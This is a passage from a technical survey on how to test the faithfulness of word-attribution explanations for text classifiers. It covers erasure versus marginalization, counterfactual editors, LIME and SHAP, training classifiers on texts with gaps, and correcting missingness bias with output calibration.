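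Occlusion, the only method in Zaman and Belinkov's study that removes one word at a time, had an average correlation of 0.15 between languages when it explained the top prediction, while the best gradient-based method reached 0.72. On comprehensiveness, the two methods were much closer, at 0.290 and 0.315. Zaman and Belinkov conclude that erasure tests unjustifiably favour methods that perturb the input, and that noise from out-of-distribution inputs hides the differences between methods.

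The rankings only partly support this. Among the 13 variants, occlusion ranked tenth in the translation test. On comprehensiveness, it ranked eleventh when it explained the top prediction but fourth when it explained the classifier's loss, a measure of error on the correct label. Occlusion therefore shows a clear advantage only when it explains the loss.

Consistency between languages is also a doubtful measure of faithfulness. The second-best method, with a correlation of 0.70, uses the activity of a layer inside the network, not the classifier's output. It can be consistent just because translated words produce similar activity. Conversely, a faithful method may give different scores because the classifier processes the two languages differently. The test avoids gaps, but we would need further evidence to choose between deletion and marginalization. Zaman and Belinkov also did not include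 marginalization.

### Writing fluent alternatives

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, used a second language model, the editor, to rewrite important words. They trained it to fill in missing words so that a text fits a given label. The test has four steps:

1. The attribution method ranks the words of a text.
2. The test masks the top 10% and asks the editor to fill them in with words that suit the opposite label.
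3. The classifier, which sees only the completed text, predicts a label.
4. If the label has not changed, the test masks another 10% and repeats the procedure, up to 50%.

The explanation is supposed to be more faithful when the editor has to rewrite fewer words. The editor produces ordinary text, so the classifier's input should not contain any gaps.

To check this, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted a text as out-of-distribution if the classifier assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. They used two versions of Gemma-2b, an autoregressive language model from Google, on SST-2. One was fine-tuned on the task, and the other was trained only to follow instructions in general. The table gives the range across three attribution methods.

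| Replacement | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Words from one of three editors | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Attention masking | 0.0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Mask token | 0.0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Unknown token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |

For the instruction-tuned model, the editors avoid most of the problem that other replacements cause. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take the low figures for the fine-tuned model to mean that fine-tuning makes it more resilient to damaged text. But the mask token and attention masking produced fewer unusual texts than the roughly 1% expected among intact sentences, so it seems more likely that the fine-tuned model's probabilities no longer show whether a text is unusual. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite research finding that fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to this kind of change.

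The rankings of attribution methods followed a similar pattern. With the instruction-tuned model, the three editors produced closely matching rankings, while the other replacements produced inconsistent ones. With the fine-tuned model, all the replacements produced similar rankings. These results are compatible with the reversals that Pham and colleagues found, because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh compared gradient methods, KernelSHAP and erasure by zeroing, but not marginalization.

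Erasure did fairly well in their test. On SST-2, the editors had to rewrite 33% to 37% of the words to change the fine-tuned model's label when erasure chose the words, and 44% to 46% when the words were chosen at random. A simple gradient method needed slightly fewer, 32% to 35%. For the instruction-tuned model, erasure needed about 41% and random choice 44% to 45%. This smaller gap may mean that explanations are less reliable for models without task-specific training, although every average also includes texts whose label never changed within the 50% limit on rewriting.

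Even with fluent text, the test may favour marginalization over erasure. The editor replaces words with plausible alternatives, and marginalization scores words by how much such alternatives change the prediction. Marginalization might therefore do well for the same reason as under AUC_rep, although the match would be looser because the edits are meant to produce the opposite label and change several words together. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editor may exploit the classifier's shortcuts. If the classifier reacts strongly to "not", an editor could change the label by inserting "not" in any gap, even if the original word there had no influence.

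### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can also test explanations on models built so that the important features are known. *AttributionLab* (2023) did this with artificial image classifiers. It ranked explanation methods by perturbation tests and by how well they matched the known important pixels. The two rankings agreed much less when the perturbed pixels took values absent from the training data. This supports the suspicion that unfamiliar inputs distort the tests as well as the explanations, though only for images.

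*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses SST-2 sentences to check a faithfulness test before relying on it. The study explains a language model's internal features, not words, but the same problem arises in both cases. When a method does badly on ordinary text, either the method is unfaithful or the test cannot detect faithfulness. The study selects sentences with exactly one sentiment word and pairs each with a copy that lacks this word, so that the cause of any change in sentiment is known. A test that misses such an obvious cause is not worth using. However, the shortened copy has a gap where the word was, so part of the change in the model's output could still be an artefact.

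Adding a word avoids that gap. The same study appends a short clause with a sentiment word to neutral sentences. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) inserts random adjectives before nouns in e-SNLI and other datasets. When the prediction changes, it checks whether the model's written explanation mentions the new adjective. A similar test could require an attribution method to give the adjective a high score when the prediction changes.

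Even this test would favour deletion, because deleting the inserted adjective restores the original, ordinary sentence and so measures the adjective's effect without any artefact. Marginalization would compare the adjective with other words in the same position, and BERT might fill that position with adjectives that change the prediction just as much. A fair comparison would require knowing how the classifier uses words in the original text, where deleting one leaves a gap.

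## Removing many words, and adapting the classifier to gaps

Leave-one-out puts a single gap in each text. LIME and SHAP, two of the most widely used explanation methods, score words using many versions of a text, most of which have several gaps. Their scores therefore depend much more than leave-one-out scores on how the classifier handles damaged input.

### LIME and SHAP

Marco Tulio Ribeiro and two colleagues introduced LIME in 2016. It makes many copies of a text, often about 1,000, removes a random set of words from each and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are still present. In simplified notation, the quantity to minimise, which Hase and colleagues give in full, is

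$$\sum_{k} \pi_k \Big( f(x^{(k)}) - \beta_0 - \sum_i \beta_i z_i^{(k)} \Big)^2 + \text{penalty}$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th version of the text, and $z_i^{(k)}$ is 1 if that version still contains word $i$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $\pi_k$ is larger for versions that resemble the full text, and the penalty discourages large coefficients. The coefficient $\beta_i$ is the score for word $i$, and it estimates how much the output rises when the word is present. With the default settings, the number of words removed varies at random and averages about half the words in the text.

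Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. Its general-purpose form, KernelSHAP, also fits a linear model to randomly reduced versions of the input, but weights them so that the coefficients are Shapley values.

Suppose that only the two adjectives in "a brilliant, superb film" can be removed, and that the classifier gives the full text a probability of 0.99 for positive, 0.97 with either adjective removed, and 0.50 with both removed. Leave-one-out gives each adjective a score of 0.02. LIME, with equal weights and no penalty, compares the average output with "brilliant" (0.98) to the average without it (0.735), so the word scores 0.245. Its Shapley value is also 0.245. Both methods include the text with both adjectives removed, so their scores reflect the adjectives' joint effect, which leave-one-out misses.

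But the higher score depends on the classifier's output for "a , film". If the broken grammar lowered that output from 0.50 to 0.10, each adjective would score 0.445, even though the classifier would treat the adjectives in intact sentences as before.

Heavily reduced versions have even more influence in longer texts. A word's Shapley value gives equal weight to each possible number of other words present, from none to all. In a 20-word text, the leave-one-out comparison, with all 19 other words present, gets only 5% of the weight. Half of the weight goes to comparisons in which at least ten of the other words are missing. The values also add up to the prediction on the full text minus the prediction on a text with every word removed, and ordinary training data contain no such text.

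### How much accuracy the gaps cost

Pham and colleagues measured how much gaps reduce a BERT classifier's accuracy. The table gives the loss in percentage points.

| | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on intact texts | 87.83% | 90.92% | 69.10% |
| Loss with one token deleted | 3.52 | 4.92 | 1.10 |
| Loss with one token replaced using BERT | 2.20 | 4.86 | 0.24 |
| Loss with about half the tokens deleted, as in LIME | 16.38 | 25.74 | 17.85 |

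LIME's deletions lower accuracy to about 71% on SST and 65% on e-SNLI, a loss in both cases of a little over two fifths of the classifier's advantage over random guessing. On MultiRC, which has only two classes, accuracy falls to 51%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

Pham and colleagues conclude that deleting one word does so little harm that leave-one-out hardly needs realistic replacements. The accuracy figures do not quite justify this, because accuracy changes only when the predicted label changes, while an attribution score also reflects smaller changes in the classifier's output. Single deletions could therefore produce misleading scores without reducing accuracy. For example, replacing a comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun." with [PAD] left the label unchanged but gave that comma a high score.

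The large losses in the last row are also ambiguous. Someone who sees only half of a premise and half of a hypothesis often cannot tell how they relate, so part of the 25.74-point loss must come from missing information. The rest may come from the input being unusual, but the table does not show how much.

### Filling LIME's gaps with BERT

If broken grammar distorts LIME's scores, filling the gaps with plausible words should improve them. Pham and colleagues tested this by having BERT fill every gap in LIME's reduced texts. Averaging over all candidate words would have been too slow, so they used only BERT's most probable word for each gap. Filling the gaps one at a time gave similar results to filling them all at once.

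They justify the shortcut by noting that BERT's top prediction has most of the probability, at least 0.81. But that figure comes only from sentences with one hidden word, which BERT predicted correctly. With half the words missing, BERT has far less context, and its top prediction is probably one of many reasonable ones. LIME with BERT is therefore a rougher approximation to averaging than input marginalization is.

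On SST-2, the BERT version did slightly but consistently better under ROAR, the test that retrains the classifier after removing the highest-scored words. It did better at 10%, 20% and 30% of tokens removed, whether the test deleted them or replaced them using BERT. The deletion result is more convincing because the test then doesn't share BERT with the explanation method. However, ROAR measures the performance of a newly trained classifier rather than the one being explained.

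The same change did not bring the explanations closer to the words people highlighted in SST. Higher scores are better in this table.

| Method | IoU | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, deletion | 0.276 | 0.476 | 0.608 | 0.534 |
| LIME, deletion | 0.319 | 0.483 | 0.688 | 0.568 |
| LIME, gaps filled by pre-trained BERT | 0.317 | 0.463 | 0.700 | 0.557 |
| LIME, gaps filled by BERT trained further on SST-2 | 0.313 | 0.467 | 0.689 | 0.557 |

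The three versions of LIME hardly differ, and all of them agree with people better than leave-one-out does, even though LIME's inputs are the most damaged. LIME may benefit from handling redundant words such as "brilliant" and "superb", and averaging over 1,000 altered inputs may even out some of the classifier's erratic reactions.

BERT can also put the original word back. The linear model then counts the word as missing although it is still in the classifier's input, which pulls the word's score towards zero. Input marginalization has the same problem with predictable words, but the problem should be milder in LIME, because LIME often also removes the nearby words that make a word predictable.

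For longer texts, removing whole sentences avoids most of the broken grammar. A ten-sentence film review still reads normally with one sentence removed, apart from an occasional pronoun that has lost its antecedent. The scores are coarser, since they show which sentence mattered but not which word. This approach does not help with SST-2 or SNLI, where each text is usually a single sentence or phrase.

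### Training the classifier on texts with gaps

One can also train the classifier on texts with gaps, instead of making the erased input more natural. Hase and colleagues call their version counterfactual training. Each training batch contains the usual texts and a copy of each with tokens removed at random. The share of tokens kept in a copy is chosen at random from 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and the copy has the same label as the original.

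Hase and colleagues defend keeping the label, even though removing "not" from a review can reverse its meaning. They argue that the gaps are visible, so the classifier can learn that the missing words might have mattered. A good classifier would then base its probabilities on the remaining evidence and be less certain when little is left.

One can make this more precise. If $v$ stands for the visible words and $w$ for the missing ones, the best possible prediction from the visible words is

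$$p(y \mid v) = \sum_w p(w \mid v)\, p(y \mid v, w)$$

This is an average over all completions of the text, weighted by their probability in the task's data. If the classifier were also perfect on intact texts, its output for "It 's a [MASK] ." would therefore equal $m$, the average that input marginalization estimates with BERT. Counterfactual training is meant to produce the same quantity without a separate language model, and it needs only one run per erased input.

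Like marginalization, an ideal classifier trained on reduced texts would give predictable words such as "hot" in "hot air balloons" scores near zero. Real classifiers only approximate this ideal. Training on reduced texts also teaches the classifier to predict the correct labels, while marginalization averages the classifier's own outputs, including its mistakes.

Adapting the classifier to gaps reduces accuracy slightly. Hase and colleagues trained BERT classifiers on six datasets with and without this adaptation and compared the best of ten random seeds for each.

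| Dataset | Ordinary training | Counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.84% | 85.08% |
| SST-2 | 92.89% | 92.43% |
| BoolQ | 74.16% | 73.76% |
| FEVER | 89.66% | 89.72% |
| Evidence Inference | 58.81% | 57.35% |
| MultiRC | 68.96% | 67.76% |

The average loss is 0.7 points. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage, FEVER contains claims to check against evidence, and Evidence Inference contains questions about the results of medical trials.

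When Hase and colleagues removed random tokens from SNLI pairs, classifiers with counterfactual training were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones. The choice of replacement also no longer made much difference, although attention masking still beat the zero vector by 2.23 points with 80% of the tokens missing. For such classifiers, they consider deletion as good as attention masking or [MASK]. However, they trained a separate set of classifiers for each replacement, so a classifier that has learned to handle one kind of gap may still handle another badly.

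Random gaps also differ from the gaps that explanation methods create, because a deletion metric removes exactly the words that matter most, which random removal rarely does. Hase and colleagues tried training on real explanations in the last pass through the data, but the explanations kept changing as the classifier learned, the training took a lot of computation, and the resulting classifiers sometimes seemed no more robust than ordinary ones. Using real explanations throughout training could require up to 1,000 times as many runs of the classifier.

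Another limit is that the reduced copies in the training data all lack at least half their tokens, while leave-one-out removes only about 5% of a 20-token text. Its inputs fall between the full texts and the reduced copies, so they are probably not far out of distribution, but the classifier was not trained on texts with so few tokens missing.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) adapts classifiers to missing words through masked fine-tuning, which leaves half of each batch intact and masks the other half at rates between 0% and 100%. The researchers applied it to RoBERTa on 16 datasets and used statistical tests to check whether masked inputs had become in-distribution. On these classifiers, explanation methods that mask words were consistently more faithful, according to a test that also masks words. Such a test favours methods that use the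 same replacement anyway, so training on masked inputs may be only part of the reason. The language model Steerling-8B extends the approach to pre-training, during which its developers masked any share of the tokens.

### Why fragments looked sufficient

Counterfactual training also changes how good explanations appear to be. Hase and colleagues compared explanations of both kinds of classifier using sufficiency, the fall in confidence when only the selected words remain (lower is better), and comprehensiveness, the fall when those words are removed (higher is better). Both are given in percentage points.

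| Data and method | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, counterfactual | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, random search | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |
| SNLI, LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 | 82.18 | 75.34 |
| SNLI, integrated gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 | 34.01 | 43.22 |
| SST-2, random search | −0.91 | 2.70 | 56.11 | 48.98 |
| SST-2, LIME | 1.98 | 5.92 | 52.42 | 45.75 |

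Random search tries up to 1,000 sets of words of a given size and keeps the best. A negative sufficiency means that the classifier was more confident on the fragments the search found than on the full texts.

The ordinary classifier made the search easy because it was often confident about fragments for no good reason. An SNLI pair of 24 tokens has 276 two-token fragments. If the classifier is almost certain of its original label for one such fragment in a hundred by accident, there is a 94% chance that the pair has at least one of these fragments, and a search that keeps only the best result will probably find it. That fragment gets an excellent score even though it doesn't contain the evidence that the classifier used in the full pair.

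A classifier trained on many fragments learns that two words usually do not determine the relation between premise and hypothesis, so it gives most such fragments moderate probabilities. A fragment then scores well only if it contains real evidence, or at least a cue from the training data such as "sleeping". The worse result of 15.38 is therefore more credible.

The results on SST-2 suggest that the search did not simply become less effective. Hase and colleagues used the 500 shortest sentences there, which let them try every possible set of words. The best achievable sufficiency was −0.91 for the ordinary classifiers and 2.68 for the others, almost identical to what random search found.

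Integrated gradients improved on both measures after the change, for no obvious reason. LIME still trailed random search on SNLI, but its disadvantage in sufficiency shrank from 21.5 points to 11.7. The search probably gained some of its lead on ordinary classifiers by exploiting accidental confidence, which LIME does not look for.

### Whether it is still the same classifier

Hase and colleagues reject ROAR as an explanation of a single trained model because retraining produces a different model. The same objection seems to apply to their own proposal. A classifier trained on texts with words removed may have learned to rely on several redundant words where the original classifier relied on one, and its explanations would then be poor evidence about the original.

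They answer that the retrained classifier should replace the original rather than serve as a proxy for it. In ROAR, and in an evaluation method called EVAL-X, one network does the task and another, trained on reduced inputs, is used to judge the explanations. With counterfactual training, the same network makes the predictions and is the one being explained. Keyon Vafa and three colleagues independently arrived at an equivalent solution in 2021 and used it to explain language models' successive word choices.

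This answer works for developers who have not yet chosen a classifier. They have to pick one of many networks anyway, since a different random seed gives a different model. They can reasonably prefer one that is 0.7 points less accurate if it has learned from data how to respond to gaps. Hase and colleagues add that it would be a mistake to prefer an ordinary classifier because its explanations score better, when those scores come from untrained behaviour.

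The objection still applies when the classifier already exists and someone wants to know why it made a particular decision. An auditor examining last year's rejected applications cannot explain those decisions with a network trained this year, even if both networks classify almost all real texts the same way. People who can use a model only through a company's online service also cannot retrain it, so they need a correction that leaves the model unchanged.

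### Missingness bias as a shift between classes

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied the shift towards some classes that removal can cause. They found that transformers allow a more natural way of leaving features out, which avoids much of the problem. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, credit them with a measure of it. One counts how often the classifier predicts each class on intact inputs and on erased inputs, then computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of frequencies:

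$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_c p'_c \ln \frac{p'_c}{p_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of intact inputs that the classifier assigns to class $c$, and $p'_c$ is the share of erased inputs. If a sentiment classifier labels half of all intact reviews negative but 80% of the erased ones, the divergence is

$$0.8 \ln \frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln \frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.19$$

It is zero when the frequencies are equal.

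The measure uses only overall frequencies, so it misses errors that cancel out. If removing words turned 100 positive predictions negative and 100 negative ones positive, the divergence would be zero, even though 200 explanations might be wrong. Zero is also not always the right target. Suppose 60% of reviews are positive and nearly all words are missing. A sensible classifier would label almost every fragment positive, since that is the best guess without evidence, and its divergence would be about 0.51. A high divergence can therefore reflect a sound response to missing information as well as an artefact.

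### Correcting the output of a frozen classifier

Sridhar and colleagues propose to leave the classifier unchanged and correct its outputs. Before a network converts its results to probabilities, it has one unrestricted number per class, called a logit. Their method, MCal, takes the vector of logits $z$ for an erased input and applies an affine transformation, which multiplies it by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

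$$z' = Wz + b$$

With two classes, $W$ and $b$ contain six numbers in total, and with three classes twelve. Fitting them requires pairs of intact and erased inputs. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected output for the erased input matches the label the classifier itself gave to the intact one. This problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in an inferior local solution. In experiments with different amounts of data, every fit took at most five seconds.

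The bias depends on how much is missing, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend having a separate correction for each removal rate, such as 10% or 20%, and using the one closest to the input's rate. A single correction for all rates usually did worse than retraining.

Their experiments cover medical images, tables of patient data and two sets of multiple-choice medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. They did not test sentiment or entailment. For the exam questions, they used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an autoregressive language model, and replaced 0% to 90% of the words with the string "UNKWORDS". Their manuscript gives the following average divergences.

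| Treatment | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| Deleting the words instead | 0.150 | 0.259 |
| Attention masking | 0.027 | 0.140 |
| Retraining on texts with gaps | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| MCal | 0.0009 | 0.0090 |

MCal reduces the divergence by a factor of about 170 on MedQA and 21 on MedMCQA. Sridhar and colleagues infer that missingness bias is often a superficial property of the output rather than a deep fault in how the network represents damaged text. They also report that the correction did not reduce accuracy.

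These two datasets may be unusually favourable. Their classes are the letters of the answer options, whose order is arbitrary. If a model tends to answer "A" when a question is unintelligible, that bias is unrelated to the content, and adding a constant to each class's logit can largely remove it. A sentiment classifier's bias towards negative may instead depend on which words remain. The filler also matters, since "UNKWORDS" is stranger than most. On MedQA, attention masking alone removed more than four fifths of the divergence.

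Retraining appears useless on MedQA, whereas Hase and colleagues found large gains. The results may differ because Hase and colleagues measured accuracy on fine-tuned BERT classifiers rather than class frequencies. The retraining may also have been too short, as longer retraining sometimes outperformed MCal on the patient data.

A smaller divergence does not by itself mean better explanations. Sridhar and colleagues tested this on brain scans and found that LIME and SHAP had better sufficiency after the correction. But the correction trains the output for an erased input to match the label for the intact one, and sufficiency improves when a classifier keeps its confidence with features missing. The score could therefore improve even if the ranking of the features stayed the same. For text, they give one example, an exam question explained with GPT-4o-mini. After the correction, "hematuria"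 (blood in the urine), a telling symptom, gained importance. They say experts would have to confirm this kind of result.

### What a correction does to the order of words

For leave-one-out in a two-class task such as SST-2, a simple calculation shows how much an output correction can achieve. The log-odds of a class are then the difference between its logit and the other one, here with a natural logarithm. Let $d$ be the log-odds on the full text and $d_i$ the log-odds after removing word $i$. Suppose that the correction replaces each $d_i$ with $\alpha d_i + \gamma$, where $\alpha$ is positive, and is the same for every word in the text. The corrected score is

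$$s'_i = d - \alpha d_i - \gamma$$

and the difference between the scores of two words is

$$s'_i - s'_j = \alpha\,(d_j - d_i)$$

Before the correction, the difference was $d_j - d_i$. The correction does not change its sign, so the words keep their order. Correcting the prediction on the full text as well would not change the order, because $d$ cancels out. The same holds for scores based on probabilities.

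Suppose the log-odds are 4 on the full text and 1, 2 and 3.5 after removing each of three words separately. The scores are 3, 2 and 0.5. If removal typically lowers the log-odds by 1, adding 1 back to the log-odds after each removal gives scores of 2, 1 and −0.5. The last word now counts slightly against the class, which may be a worthwhile improvement, but the ranking is unchanged. A test that uses only the ranking, such as a deletion metric run on the original classifier, would give the same result.

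MCal's separate corrections for different removal rates do not affect this argument, because removing any one word from the same text gives the same rate. If the comma outranks "fun" because the classifier reacts badly to a gap in the comma's position, such a correction cannot put them in the right order, since it removes only the part of the artefact that does not vary by position.

The general matrix can escape this limit by using the level of the logits as well as their difference. With two classes, the corrected log-odds have the form

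$$d' = a_1 z_1 + a_2 z_2 + \gamma$$

The order is certain to stay the same only if $a_1$ is positive and $a_2 = -a_1$, since $d'$ then depends only on $z_1 - z_2$. Suppose that removing one word gives logits of 3 and 1, and removing another gives 5 and 3.5. The log-odds are 2 and 1.5, so the second word ranks higher. With $a_1 = 1$, $a_2 = -0.5$ and $\gamma = 0$, the corrected values are 2.5 and 3.25, so the first word ranks higher. The order changes because the corrected values also depend on the overall size of the logits, which is larger in the second case and cannot be seen in the class probabilities. Sridhar and colleagues' experiments on text do not test whether this information improves the ranking.

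With three classes, even adding a constant to one logit can change the order. Suppose removing one word from an entailment pair gives the probabilities in the first row, removing another gives those in the second, and gaps generally make contradiction three times too likely relative to the other classes.

| Removed word | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
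| First word | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Second word | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.64 |

Before the correction, removing the second word lowers the probability of entailment more, so that word scores higher. Dividing the probability of contradiction by three and rescaling reverses the order, because much of the second word's apparent effect came from the classifier's general lean towards contradiction. An output correction can therefore help leave-one-out more in natural language inference than in two-class sentiment analysis.

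SHAP removes words at many different rates, so MCal applies different corrections to different versions of the same text. With two classes and scores in log-odds, adding a different constant at each rate does not change the order of the Shapley values. Each constant depends only on how many words are missing, and the Shapley formula divides its effect equally among all the words. The order can change if the multiplier $\alpha$ also varies with the rate, because some removal rates then affect the Shapley values more than others.
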